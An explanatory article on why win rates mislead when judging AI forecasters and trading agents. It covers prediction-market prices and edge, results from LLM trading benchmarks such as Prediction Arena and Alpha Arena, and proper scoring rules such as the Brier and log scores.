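# Win rate versus the size of gains and losses in judging AI forecasters and decision agents

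## Prices, odds and what a track record contains

A win rate, or hit rate, is the share of forecasts or bets that turned out right. Sports tipsters advertise it, and benchmarks for AI systems that predict events or trade on their predictions report it. It doesn't measure how much each bet gained or lost. A gain of three cents and a loss of ninety-seven cents each count as one outcome, so a trader can be right most of the time and still lose money. Researchers and gamblers have other measures, including scoring rules, which grade a stated probability once the outcome is known, and closing line value, which compares the odds a bettor took with the last odds before the event began.

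The choice of measure matters more now that developers test language models on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts on future events. The largest are Kalshi, which holds a US federal licence, and Polymarket. In some of these tests the model only gives probabilities, and in others it trades with real money. Scoring in both cases depends on a few basic quantities, starting with the price of a contract.

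### Prices as probabilities

The standard prediction market contract pays $1 if a named event happens by a set date and nothing if it does not. A matching No contract pays $1 if the event does not happen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), people commonly read a Yes price of $0.60 as a market belief that the event has a 60% chance. This is because someone who buys at that price gains $0.40 if the event happens and loses $0.60 if it does not, so they break even on average only if the chance is 60%. Traders who think the chance is higher have a reason to buy, those who think it is lower have a reason to sell, and the price settles where the two sides balance.

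*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) shows that the market price equals traders' mean belief exactly if they maximise the logarithm of their wealth and rich and poor traders hold similar opinions. Under other attitudes to risk, the price differs from the mean belief, typically by less than a percentage point when beliefs span ten points. The gap is generally very small for prices between 0.20 and 0.80 and widest near 0 and 1. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, for example, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55, while polls found that about 62% of people expected him to win. These figures are compatible because the polls measured how many people expected Bush to win, while the price reflected how sure people were. Under every set of assumptions that Wolfers and Zitzewitz fitted to the two numbers, the mean belief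 was close to the price.

The mean belief can be wrong. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, compared more than 300,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025 with the outcomes. The prices were good predictors overall, but cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied and expensive ones won more often. Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias. The errors were small in percentage points, but they occurred at the two ends of the scale, and about two-thirds of the prices were either 10 cents or less or 90 cents or more.

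### Odds and the bookmaker's margin

Bookmakers quote odds instead of prices. Decimal odds give the total payout per unit staked, including the stake, so they are the inverse of a price. A contract at 0.20 corresponds to odds of 5.0, and one at 0.97 to odds of about 1.03. Bookmakers make money by quoting odds slightly worse than fair. The inverse odds on all the outcomes of an event then add up to more than 1, and the excess measures the bookmaker's margin.

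Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.60 on one tennis player and 2.40 on the other.

- The inverse odds are 1/1.60 = 0.625 and 1/2.40 = 0.417, which add up to 1.042.
- Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40.
- At those probabilities a unit staked on either player returns 0.96 on average (0.60 × 1.60, or 0.40 × 2.40), so the bettor loses 4% either way.

The method assumes an equal loss on both sides. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, point out that this contradicts the favourite–longshot bias, under which bettors tend to lose less on favourites. They review two older alternatives. Shin's method treats the margin as the bookmaker's protection against bettors with inside information. The power method raises all the inverse odds to the same power, chosen so that the results add up to 1. Their own method lowers each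 of the inverse odds by the same number of standard errors. On 90,014 football matches, it beat the older methods for most of the five bookmakers they studied.

The choice of conversion hardly matters for the tennis match, since the power method gives 0.606 and 0.394, but it matters a great deal when one side is a heavy favourite. With odds of 1.02 and 15, simple division gives the outsider a 6.4% chance and the power method gives 2.6%. Anyone who claims to have beaten the bookmaker on outsiders has to say which conversion they used.

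An exchange has no bookmaker, but there is a similar gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. Bürgi and colleagues describe a Kalshi contract on US inflation that cost 32 cents for Yes and 72 cents for No on one day in May 2025, so a pair certain to pay 100 cents cost 104. The No offer at 72 came from someone bidding 28 cents for Yes, so the midpoint of the Yes price was 30. Kalshi also charged whoever accepted a standing offer a fee of 0.07 × price × (1 − price) per contract. The fee added about 1.5 cents to a Yes at 32 cents, so a buyer paid about 33.5 cents, compared with the midpoint of 30.

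### Edge and the break-even win rate

Edge is the expected profit per unit staked:

edge = true probability ÷ price paid − 1

One dollar buys five contracts at $0.20. If the event has a 25% chance, those contracts return $1.25 on average, an edge of +25%. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives expected profit as the number of contracts times the gap between true probability and price, minus what the buyer loses when a large order pushes the price up.

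Edge is zero when the true probability equals the price, so the win rate a buyer needs to break even is the price plus a little for fees. Winning 60% of the time is a 20% profit for someone who pays 0.50 and a 14% loss for someone who pays 0.70, so judging a win rate requires knowing the prices paid. For a trader who buys one contract on each of many questions at different prices, the break-even win rate is the average price paid. The calculation is more complicated when stakes are unequal.

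The same gap between win rate and price has a larger effect on percentage returns when the price is low. Bürgi and colleagues calculate that buyers lose 40% of their money on 5-cent contracts that win 3% of the time, but earn about 3% on 95-cent contracts that win 98% of the time. On Kalshi, buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their stakes, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made small gains.

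*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which language models trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. The paper argues that buying a contract at $0.99 provides almost no information about skill, while buying at $0.20 and being right demonstrates a real edge, more strongly the more often it happens. The repetition is essential, because a fairly priced $0.20 contract wins one time in five for any buyer, skilled or not, and a single success proves very little. Purchases at $0.99 can also be informative if the contracts are worth only $0.90, although it would take a fair number of them to show that the buyer was overpaying.

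Nobody knows the true probability of a real event, so an edge in forecasting one is always an estimate. Some authors use "edge" for something they can observe. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper on the Prophet Arena benchmark, defines it as the model's stated probability divided by the market price. That ratio measures the advantage implied by the model's forecast, so an overconfident model will appear to have advantages that do not exist.

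### Forecasters and decision agents

A forecaster states probabilities, while a decision agent chooses which questions to act on, how much to stake and when to exit a position. One system can do both jobs and be good at one but bad at the other. The benchmarks differ in which job they test.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) test forecasting alone in *Foresight Arena*, where agents submit probabilities for a set of Polymarket questions and never trade. They object to measuring forecasting by profit because profit mixes accuracy with timing, position size and appetite for risk. Prediction Arena tests all four together. Zhang and colleagues gave each of six models $10,000 on Kalshi and let it make decisions every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days, with no more than 15% of the account in any one market. On Polymarket, the models also had to find their own markets. Prophet Arena falls between the two,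 since the models state probabilities and the researchers then apply simulated trading rules to them.

Gu and colleagues use small examples to show how much the ability to forecast accurately can differ from the ability to trade profitably. In one, a forecaster puts an event at 90% when the market price is 0.50 and the true chance is 60%. The forecast is off by 30 percentage points and the price by only 10. A trader who follows the forecast and buys still makes 0.10 per contract on average, because the forecast and the true chance are both above the price.

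When there are more than two outcomes, an agent can also lose money on average by betting on a forecast that is more accurate than the market prices. Gu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which three outcomes have true chances of 5%, 10% and 85%, prices of 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01, and forecasts of 61%, 39% and 0%. The prices and forecasts are both far from the true chances, but the forecasts are closer by squared error. An agent that bets on the outcome where forecast and price differ most will buy the first outcome at 0.10. It is worth 0.05, so the agent has an edge of −50%. This cannot happen on a single yes/no contract without costs, because a forecast nearer the truth than the price is always on the same side of the price as the truth.

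### What a full record holds

To judge both abilities an evaluator needs seven things for every question. The entries below describe one losing bet.

| Item | Example | What a win rate keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Snow in Denver on Friday, Yes side | One more in the count |
| Time | Tuesday, 09:00 | Nothing |
| Price | 0.20 | Nothing |
| Stated probability | 0.25 | Nothing for a bet; for a forecast, only whether it is above one half |
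| Stake | $50, for 250 contracts | Nothing |
| Exit | Held until the event settled | Nothing, or a rule about which trades to count |
| Outcome | No snow | Right or wrong |

If a forecaster gives snow a 25% chance and no snow falls, the forecaster scores a hit because the forecast was below 50%. A trader who bought Yes at 0.20 because of that forecast scores a miss. The win rates of forecasters and traders are therefore not comparable, even when they are based on the same probabilities.

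Early exits also make a win count harder to interpret, because an agent that buys at 0.20 and sells at 0.35 makes money whether or not the event happens. In Prediction Arena, the models exited between 51% and 83% of their positions before the event settled. The share of profitable trades can differ widely between early exits and positions held to settlement. GPT-5.2 made a profit on 20.9% of its early exits and 48.0% of the positions it held.

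Few published records contain all seven items. The trade records listed by Zhang and colleagues give the market, side, quantity, price and realised profit, but no stated probability; a reader would have to look for one in the models' reasoning transcripts. Foresight Arena records probabilities, market prices and outcomes, but no stakes or exits, because its agents never trade. A record of trades also omits the questions an agent considered but did not trade on. In a three-day trial of newer models with simulated money, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided to make no trades on Kalshi, and a win rate does not reflect that decision.

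### Two invented traders

The measures are easier to compare with two invented traders, because the true probabilities of their bets are known. Each trader repeatedly makes the same kind of bet on unrelated questions, holds every contract until it settles and pays no fees.

The favourite buyer pays 0.97 for contracts on events that look nearly certain. It states a probability of 0.99, which would make the contracts slightly underpriced, but the events happen 95% of the time. The long-shot buyer pays 0.20 for contracts on unlikely events and states a probability of 0.25, which is correct.

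| | Price paid | Stated probability | True probability | Win rate | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite buyer | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 95% | about −2.1% |
| Long-shot buyer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% | +25% |

The win rates are long-run averages, and a short run of bets could look quite different. The pair also doesn't show which contracts to buy. In the Kalshi data of Bürgi and colleagues, the pattern was reversed. Expensive contracts were slightly underpriced and cheap ones were badly overpriced, so a real long-shot buyer with a 25% edge would be unusual.

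## How a high win rate can hide a losing record

The favourite buyer wins 19 bets out of 20 and loses money, while the long-shot buyer wins one in four and makes money. Profit depends on the win rate and on two other quantities, the average gain on a winning bet and the average loss on a losing one:

expected profit per bet = win rate × average gain − (1 − win rate) × average loss

A contract bought at 0.97 gains 0.03 or loses 0.97. A contract bought at 0.20 gains 0.80 or loses 0.20. With one contract per bet, the two traders can expect:

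- favourite buyer: 0.95 × 0.03 − 0.05 × 0.97 = −0.02
- long-shot buyer: 0.25 × 0.80 − 0.75 × 0.20 = +0.05

Dividing by the prices paid gives the edges of −2.1% and +25%.

The break-even win rate, at which expected profit is zero, is the average loss divided by the sum of the average gain and the average loss. For contracts held until they settle, this is the price. The formula also works for positions sold early and for trades in shares or currencies, which have no fixed payout.

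*What Separates Winning Polymarket Traders from Everyone Else*, an analysis by 0xinsider, a company that sells trading data, describes a trader who won in 79.6% of 113 markets but lost $42,254 overall. With 90 wins and 23 losses, the trader's average loss must have been more than 3.9 times the average gain.

### Short records

The favourite buyer loses so rarely that a short record may contain no losses, even though each bet loses money on average. The chance of a record with no losses is 36% after 20 bets (0.95^20), 8% after 50 and 0.6% after 100. A buyer who wins all 20 bets makes 0.60 on contracts that cost 19.40, but one loss would have turned that gain into a deficit of 0.40. After 100 bets, the chance of being ahead falls to 12%, because the buyer must have no more than two losses to be ahead and the expected number is five.

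The long-shot buyer needs five wins in 20 bets to be ahead, and has a 23% chance of winning three or fewer and losing money. After 20 bets each, there is about a one-in-twelve chance that the favourite buyer has a perfect record and a profit while the long-shot buyer has a loss. Profit can therefore be as misleading as the win rate in a sample this small.

### Raising a win rate without skill

The easiest way to win often is to pick questions with nearly certain answers. A forecaster who says "no" whenever someone asks whether a government will fall this week will usually be right. A trader can do the same by buying expensive contracts. An analysis of Polymarket accounts republished by the crypto exchange MEXC calls such traders "farmers" and identifies them by extreme entry prices, profits of less than $50 per market and very frequent trading. Of the 171,000 accounts in its index, about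 38% looked "smart" by win rate alone, but only 22% did after the analysis removed the farmers.

According to the same analysis, double-counting in markets with many outcomes inflates win rates more than any other single cause. Suppose ten candidates are competing for a nomination and a trader buys No on each of them. At least nine of the ten contracts will win, whoever gets the nomination, but the trader still loses money if the ten contracts cost more than they pay out.

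Selling winners quickly can also raise the win rate. Suppose a contract's price is fair at every moment and moves in small steps. A trader buys at 0.20, sells as soon as the price reaches 0.21, and otherwise holds until the contract expires worthless. Since trading at fair prices gives no profit on average, the chance of reaching 0.21 must be 0.20 ÷ 0.21, or about 95%. The trader wins as often as the favourite buyer, even though the events happen only one time in five. But the trader has no edge, because on average there are twenty gains of one cent for each loss of twenty cents.

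Zhang and colleagues report that the models in Prediction Arena repeatedly sold winning positions too early and held losing ones to settlement. GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, never made more than $18.24 on a settled Kalshi position but lost $367.80 on one. But this habit didn't give the models high win rates, because they also sold many positions at a loss. Only 19% to 32% of their early exits were profitable.

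A trader can also keep losses out of a win rate that counts only closed positions by leaving losing positions open. On Polymarket, the holder of a worthless contract gains nothing by closing it. *In-depth analysis of 27,000 trades by Polymarket's top ten whales* (Frank, 2026) covers the ten accounts that made the most money in December 2025 and reports large numbers of these unclosed losing positions, or "zombie orders". The top account, SeriouslySirius, had a win rate of 73.7% on 4,690 closed positions, or about 3,457 wins. It also had 1,791 losing positions still open. Counting those as losses lowers its win rate to 53.3% (3,457 of 6,481). The same correction lowers the second account's win rate from 83.5% to 50.9%.

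Both accounts made millions of dollars that month anyway, because their gains were larger than their losses. Another account, RN1, had $1.76 million in realised profit and $2.68 million in losses on open positions. Frank calculates a corrected win rate of 42% and a ratio of average gain to average loss of 1.62, and concludes that the account's expected profit was negative. With that ratio, though, an account needs a win rate of only 38% to break even. RN1 lost money overall, so the ratio probably leaves out some of the losses on open positions, just as the advertised win rates did.

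Doubling the stake after each loss produces a high win rate if the evaluator counts sequences of bets instead of single bets. Someone who stakes $10 on a fair coin toss, doubles after every loss and stops after a win or six losses will gain $10 in 63 sequences out of 64. In the other sequence they lose $630, which cancels the gains from the first 63. The individual bets still win half the time. Something similar happens when a trader keeps buying a falling contract and the platform merges the purchases into one position at an average price, as Prediction Arena does. Its cap of 15% of the account per market limits how much a model can add to a losing position.

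### Prediction Arena

Zhang and colleagues ran the main Prediction Arena test with real money from January 12 to March 9, 2026. On Kalshi, the six models chose from a fixed list of 29 market series. They made 2,916 trades and held 700 positions to settlement, and all six lost money.

| Model on Kalshi | Trades | Win rate on settled positions | Return by February 14 | Return by March 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
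| Grok 4.20 checkpoint | 424 | 51.9% | −4.4% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −11.9% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −7.2% | −25.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −7.2% | −16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −25.3% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −26.8% | −30.8% |

The win rates cover the full 57 days. The paper reports a strong correlation between win rates and returns in the first phase, which ended on February 14. The model with the highest win rate had the best return, and the two with the lowest win rates had the worst, but the order of the middle three by return didn't match their order by win rate. By March 9, GLM-4.7 led with only the fourth-best win rate.

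One likely reason for the agreement is that the models made similar bets. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were on the weather. When models bet on the same kind of question at similar prices, the one that is right more often should usually do better.

The Grok 4.20 checkpoint, an early version of an xAI model, also had similar win rates but very different returns in two runs. In an earlier 23-day run on Kalshi, it won 55.2% of its settled positions and returned 10.9% over 112 trades. Its average gain was $63.89 and its average loss $3.23, so it would have broken even on those positions with a win rate of about 5%. In the main test, it won 51.9% and lost a fifth of its money. Its largest loss on one position was $927.64, more than any other model's. On February 6, after 17 straight days of correct predictions, the account was up 15.5%. Five days later, it lost 9% in less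 than six hours when several related positions settled against it.

The same six models could trade on Polymarket from February 9 to March 9, also with real money. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades and ended with its starting balance, ahead of the five that traded.

| Model on Polymarket | Trades | Win rate on settled positions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 checkpoint | 18 | 71.4% | −1.85% |
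| GPT-5.2 | 127 | 43.5% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 33.3% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 155 | 14.3% | −1.81% |
| GLM-4.7 | 95 | 10.5% | −0.09% |

On a $10,000 account, the model that won 71.4% of the time lost $185, while the model that won 10.5% of the time lost $9. Prices and stakes could explain why the model with the higher win rate lost more, and so could early exits, which count toward returns but not win rates.

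The samples are too small to rank the models by either measure. The paper doesn't give the number of settled positions on Polymarket, but with only 18 trades, a win rate of 71.4% must be 5 wins out of 7 or 10 out of 14. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 23% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. The returns are also close together, with 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst of the five models. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models on historical US share prices and found that two runs of the same model, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 points apart on average. Share trading is a different task, but the result suggests that a gap of two or three points between single runs is little evidence that one model is better than another.

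In the three-day trial with simulated money, Gemini 3.1 Pro won half its settled Polymarket positions and gained 6.02% over 76 trades, while Claude Opus 4.6 won a third and lost 10.06% over 59 trades. The model with the higher win rate also had the higher return, but Zhang and colleagues consider three days too short for any statistical conclusion.

### Alpha Arena

In an earlier contest, the two models that made money both lost money on most of their trades. The research firm Nof1 ran the first season of Alpha Arena from October 18 to November 3, 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the aim as finding out whether a language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance. Six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual contracts, which follow the price of a cryptocurrency and have no expiry date. According to the prompt that ALGOGENE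 reproduced, the models had to use leverage of 10 to 20 times, so a 1% move in a coin's price changed the money behind a position by 10% to 20%. They also had to set a profit target and an exit condition for every position.

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances of $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek. The other four models lost between 42% and 59%. Sources agree on the two winners and their returns but differ on the size of the losses. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%.

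The software company iWeaver reports that Qwen won 30.2% of about 43 trades and DeepSeek 24.4% of about 41. ALGOGENE gives the same win rate for Qwen. These are secondary accounts, but the percentages match whole numbers of wins, 13 out of 43 and 10 out of 41. To profit with those records, Qwen's average gain had to be more than 2.3 times its average loss, and DeepSeek's more than 3.1 times.

Only 23 winning trades separate these two models from a pair that lost everything they staked, so a few lucky price moves could have decided the ranking. Jim Moran, who writes about alternative data for investors, considers most public experiments of this kind too short and noisy for firm conclusions (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The same May 2026 article reported that Nof1 was preparing a second season in which the models could search the web, use more data and think for longer.

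### When a win rate is informative

A win rate is much less sensitive to outliers than profit is. In a record of 100 bets, changing one outcome moves the win rate by one percentage point, however much money was at stake, but a single large bet can determine the total profit. Profits are also concentrated among a few traders. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* puts the share taken by the top 1% of accounts at 91% for the November 2026 elections. Average profit in such a market mostly reflects the results of a few accounts.

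When all bets are at even odds and for equal stakes, the win rate alone determines the return. The return per unit staked is twice the win rate minus 1, so a trader who wins 55% of the time earns 10% of the amount staked. Sample size still matters, because the standard error of a win rate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of independent bets. A 55% record is two standard errors above 50% only after about 400 bets.

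Win rates can also help compare traders in the same market over the same period. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) compares a fleet of AI agents on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid with retail traders who held positions for about as long. Over four days in August 2026, the agents made money on 41% of 353 completed trades and the retail traders on 50% of 16,009. Only 15% of the agents active that week were profitable, compared with 53% of the retail accounts, and the fleet had lost $217,000 in total. The agents also used four to five times as much leverage, so their lower win rate explains only part of their worse results.

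When odds are unequal, the benchmark for a win rate is the price paid. The nonprofit Anti-Corruption Data Collective used this comparison to look for insider trading on Polymarket. Its *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (April 2026) defines a long-shot bet as at least $2,500 spent at a price of 0.35 or less. If prices are accurate, such bets should win no more than 35% of the time. They won 14% of the time across all markets, 25% in political markets and 52% in military and defence markets. With equal stakes, a 52% win rate at those prices means a return of at least 49%, since 0.52 ÷ 0.35 is 1.49.

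The 35% ceiling is a one-sided test. A win rate above it shows that the buyers as a group did better than the prices implied, but a 14% win rate could be good or bad, depending on how far below 0.35 the average price was. The bets are also not independent. Nineteen of them, worth $164,292, came in the hours before the US strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and won together, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of bets suggests.

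In August 2026 the group followed up with a study of 78,496 long-shot bets by 12,355 Polymarket accounts, called wallets. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* identifies 152 wallets that bet on military markets and together won more than $8 million. Landymore (2026) reports in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* that their average win rate on long shots was 97.2%.

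That number is less remarkable because the researchers selected the wallets partly for winning. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* defines "Orcas" as wallets that bet on very few topics and win more than 75% of their long shots. A wallet that makes one fairly priced bet at 0.35 has a 35% chance of a perfect record, and one that makes three such bets has a 4% chance, so a search through thousands of wallets will find some that were merely lucky. The 52% success rate is better evidence because it includes the losers. More than half of the Orcas placed their first long-shot bet within two days of opening an account, which adds to the suspicion.

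None of this proves that a particular wallet belonged to an insider. Akey and colleagues conclude that insider trading is unlikely to explain the results of Polymarket's largest winners. The two findings are compatible because the Orcas earned the highest percentage returns, while large traders and bots took most of the money.

### Binary forecasts and real exposure

A prediction market contract has only two possible payouts, so the buyer knows the largest possible loss in advance. Many decisions have no such limit. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) call yes/no payoffs "binaries" and payoffs that vary with the size of an event "vanilla". They argue that most real-world exposures are vanilla, that rare extreme events and model errors affect these far more than binaries, and that people often confuse the two.

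Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. This can be rational because the size of each move matters as well as its probability. If the market has a 90% chance of rising 1% and a 10% chance of falling 15%, a bet on a fall earns 0.6% on average, although it loses nine times out of ten.

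Another of his examples shows how a correct forecast can lead to ruin. A fund earns 1 minus the square of each day's price move, so it profits when the move is smaller than 1 and loses when it is larger. The fund predicts that the average daily move over a week will be less than 1.

| Daily moves over seven days | Average move | Forecast | Profitable days | Total result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 | Correct | 2 | +2 |
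| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.71 | Correct | 6 | −18 |

The forecast is equally good in both weeks, but the week with more profitable days is the disastrous one. Taleb also describes how Morgan Stanley correctly predicted a fall in US property prices in 2007 but lost $10 billion, because its positions made money in a mild decline but lost heavily in a severe one.

Multiplying a damage threshold by the probability of exceeding it underestimates the expected damage from events above it, because it ignores how far beyond the threshold the damage may go. For a Pareto distribution, in which very large values are rare but not negligible, the correct figure is higher by a factor of α/(α − 1), where α measures how quickly large values become rarer. At α = 1.16, which corresponds to 20% of people owning 80% of the wealth, the factor is about 7. If there is a 1% chance of damage above $1 billion, simple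 multiplication then gives $10 million, while the correct figure is more than $70 million. A forecaster can always be right about the 1% without providing any information about how far the damage might exceed $1 billion.

Taleb concludes that counting correct predictions works only for binary bets or for quantities without extreme values. But the count can mislead even for binary bets. The favourite buyer makes no other kind, and its win rate is misleading until someone compares it with the price of the bets.

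In 2022 Taleb and two co-authors called Tetlock's work on "superforecasters", the most accurate participants in his tournaments, a masquerade. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that Tetlock's forecasting programme had never tried to measure extreme risks. US intelligence agencies had sponsored it to improve analysts' probability judgements. It used questions that would be settled soon and that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes. On more than 400 such questions, the programme's average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'.

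They also argued that anyone who prepares for catastrophes has to decide which ones are plausible enough to be worth preparing for, and that this requires a probability judgement even if nobody states it. But they conceded that their methods probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested those methods on extreme risks.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that skill at estimating a probability gives no information about the size of the harm when extreme values dominate. They asked whether refining the estimate of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. It would matter to a trader, because buying at 0.15 when the true chance is 17% gives an expected return of about 13%. For a government preparing for a war, the number of people who might die could matter far more than the two points.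 Tetlock and his co-authors read the 2013 paper as saying that the two sides' approaches complement each other, while Taleb and his co-authors say it means the exact opposite.

There is less disagreement about measurement. Tetlock and colleagues accept that judging forecasts of extreme events would require different methods. They suggest asking forecasters to assign probabilities to the full range of outcomes, and scoring them with a rule such as the log score, which heavily penalizes giving almost no chance to something that then happens.

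## How scoring rules penalise confident errors

A model that gives an event a 55% chance and a model that gives it a 95% chance both predict that it will happen, so they are either both right or both wrong. Li, Li and Cong (2026) use this pair in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* to show what accuracy, another name for the win rate, leaves out. A trader would buy a contract at 0.80 if they believed the 95% forecast, but not if they believed the 55% one.

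Accuracy also misses differences between formulas for merging several forecasts into one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) applied a range of formulas to forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8 and got answers from 0.55 to 0.86. Accuracy scores all these answers the same because they are all above one half. It is still the usual measure in machine learning. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half the papers reported accuracy, while few reported a score that grades the probability itself.

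### The Brier and log scores

The two most common scores of that kind are:

- Brier score = (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better.
- log score = the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The best possible value is 0, and worse forecasts have more negative scores.

Evaluators average either score over many questions. Suppose the event doesn't happen:

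| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.303 | −0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.810 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | minus infinity |

When an event fails to happen, the Brier score penalises a forecast of 99.9% only slightly more than one of 99%, because the score can never exceed 1. The log score's penalty has no limit and grows by about 2.3 with each extra nine in the forecast. A single forecast of 100% on something that fails to happen makes a forecaster's average log score infinitely bad, and later forecasts can't repair it, so platforms cap the probabilities they accept. The forecasting site Metaculus accepts yes/no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

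Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating an honest probability. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, then

expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) is the same whatever the forecaster states, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q.

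Some reasonable-looking measures are not proper. If forecasters are scored by the plain gap between forecast and outcome, one who honestly gives 70% to an event with a 70% chance has an expected error of 0.42, while one who claims certainty has an expected error of 0.30. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, explains this problem and proposes a Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, as a percentage. A forecaster who says 51% for events that happen and 49% for events that don't is on the right side of 50% every time but has an index of only 51%. The article also described the index as proper, but a reader objected that on a single question it reduces to the plain gap, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the article, acknowledged the mistake. The index still ranks forecasters in the same order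 as the average Brier score.

The log score penalises the favourite buyer's overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. The buyer states a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.95. Compared with an honest forecast of 0.95, this raises its expected Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.0491, which is 3% worse, and lowers its expected log score from −0.199 to −0.240, which is 21% worse.

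### A score as an average over prices

Each of these penalties has an interpretation in money. Imagine contracts on the same event at every price c between 0 and 1, and a trader who buys one at each price below the stated probability p. Compared with someone who knows the outcome, the trader can go wrong in two ways:

- If the event doesn't happen, each contract bought at price c loses c. Over all prices from 0 to p, the losses add up to p²/2.
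- If the event happens, each contract not bought at price c is a missed gain of 1 − c. Over all prices from p to 1, the missed gains add up to (1 − p)²/2.

In both cases the total is half the Brier score. Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) showed more generally that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score is a weighted average of such losses. Proper scores differ only in how much weight they give to each price. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits an earlier version to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and loosely compares the result to building a signal out of simple waves.

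Outside markets, c is a cost ratio instead of a price. If a needless evacuation costs $1 million and a missed flood costs $9 million, c is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, and evacuation makes sense whenever the chance of a flood is higher than that.

Accuracy puts all its weight on the threshold c = 0.5, which treats false alarms and misses as equally bad. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The log score weights the loss at each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at 0.5, about 101 at 0.99 and about 1,001 at 0.999. When a forecast of 0.999 turns out wrong, thresholds between 0.99 and 0.999 account for a third of the log penalty but less than 2% of the Brier penalty.

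A scoring rule therefore measures the size of an error by the losses it would cause in hypothetical decisions at many thresholds. It gives no special weight to the price the forecaster actually paid, and it ignores the stake. The favourite buyer's exaggeration leads to bad purchases only at prices between 0.95 and 0.99. The buyer pays 0.97, so it loses 0.02 per contract on average. But the Brier score also covers all the prices at which the exaggeration does no harm, so the penalty is only 0.0016.

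Proper scores can disagree about which forecaster is better because they weight errors differently. Suppose 99 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 0.999 every time has a Brier score of 0.0100, and one who says 0.97 has a slightly worse 0.0103. But the second forecaster has the better log score, −0.065 against −0.070.

The choice between scoring rules depends on which mistakes matter. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes a description of the log score as a value judgement that treats giving zero probability to a merely very unlikely event as "an unforgivable sin". Metaculus uses log scores because forecasting rare, consequential events is one of its main goals. The log score is also directly related to the growth of a bettor's bankroll.

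An evaluator who knows which decisions the forecasts will inform can average over only the relevant thresholds. Critics in medicine objected that the Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would use. In response, Flores and colleagues derived versions of both scores that cover only a chosen range, such as 5% to 20% for a biopsy. Over that range, forecasts of 0.30 and 0.90 for the same event get the same score, because both are above every threshold in it.

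Evaluators of AI agents can also give some thresholds more weight than others. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers agents that estimate their own chance of finishing a task. An agent that is wrongly confident of success may delay asking a human for help, so an evaluator might give extra weight to the thresholds at which the agent should ask. The score stays strictly proper as long as every threshold keeps some weight.

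### Calibration and discrimination

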